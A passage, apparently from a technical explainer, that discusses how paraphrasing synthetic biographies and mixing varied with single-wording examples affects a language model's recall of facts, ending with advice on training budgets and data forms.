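| 16,667 people with five shuffled wordings, 16,667 with one | 200,000 | 91.7% | 183,000 |

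Rewording without reordering is worse than covering more people. With both, the model recalls twice as many facts as it does with one biography per person, even though the biographies cover only a fifth as many people. The mixed plan in the last row does best, because the varied biographies of some people help the model learn about the others. Its accuracy is the average of 96.6% for people with varied biographies and 86.8% for the others.

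These accuracy figures come from experiments with 100,000 people in each group, so they may not hold exactly for smaller groups. Increasing the share of people with only one biography might improve results further, but at some point there would be too few varied examples to benefit the people with only one.

The table also assumes that the model trains for long enough, which in the original experiment meant hundreds of readings per person. If the training budget allows only a few passes, the developer should try two or three wordings as well as five and compare the results at the planned number of training steps. With real documents and a large budget, it makes sense to stop paraphrasing once accuracy levels off and use the remaining tokens for other forms, such as explanations, timelines and comparisons.
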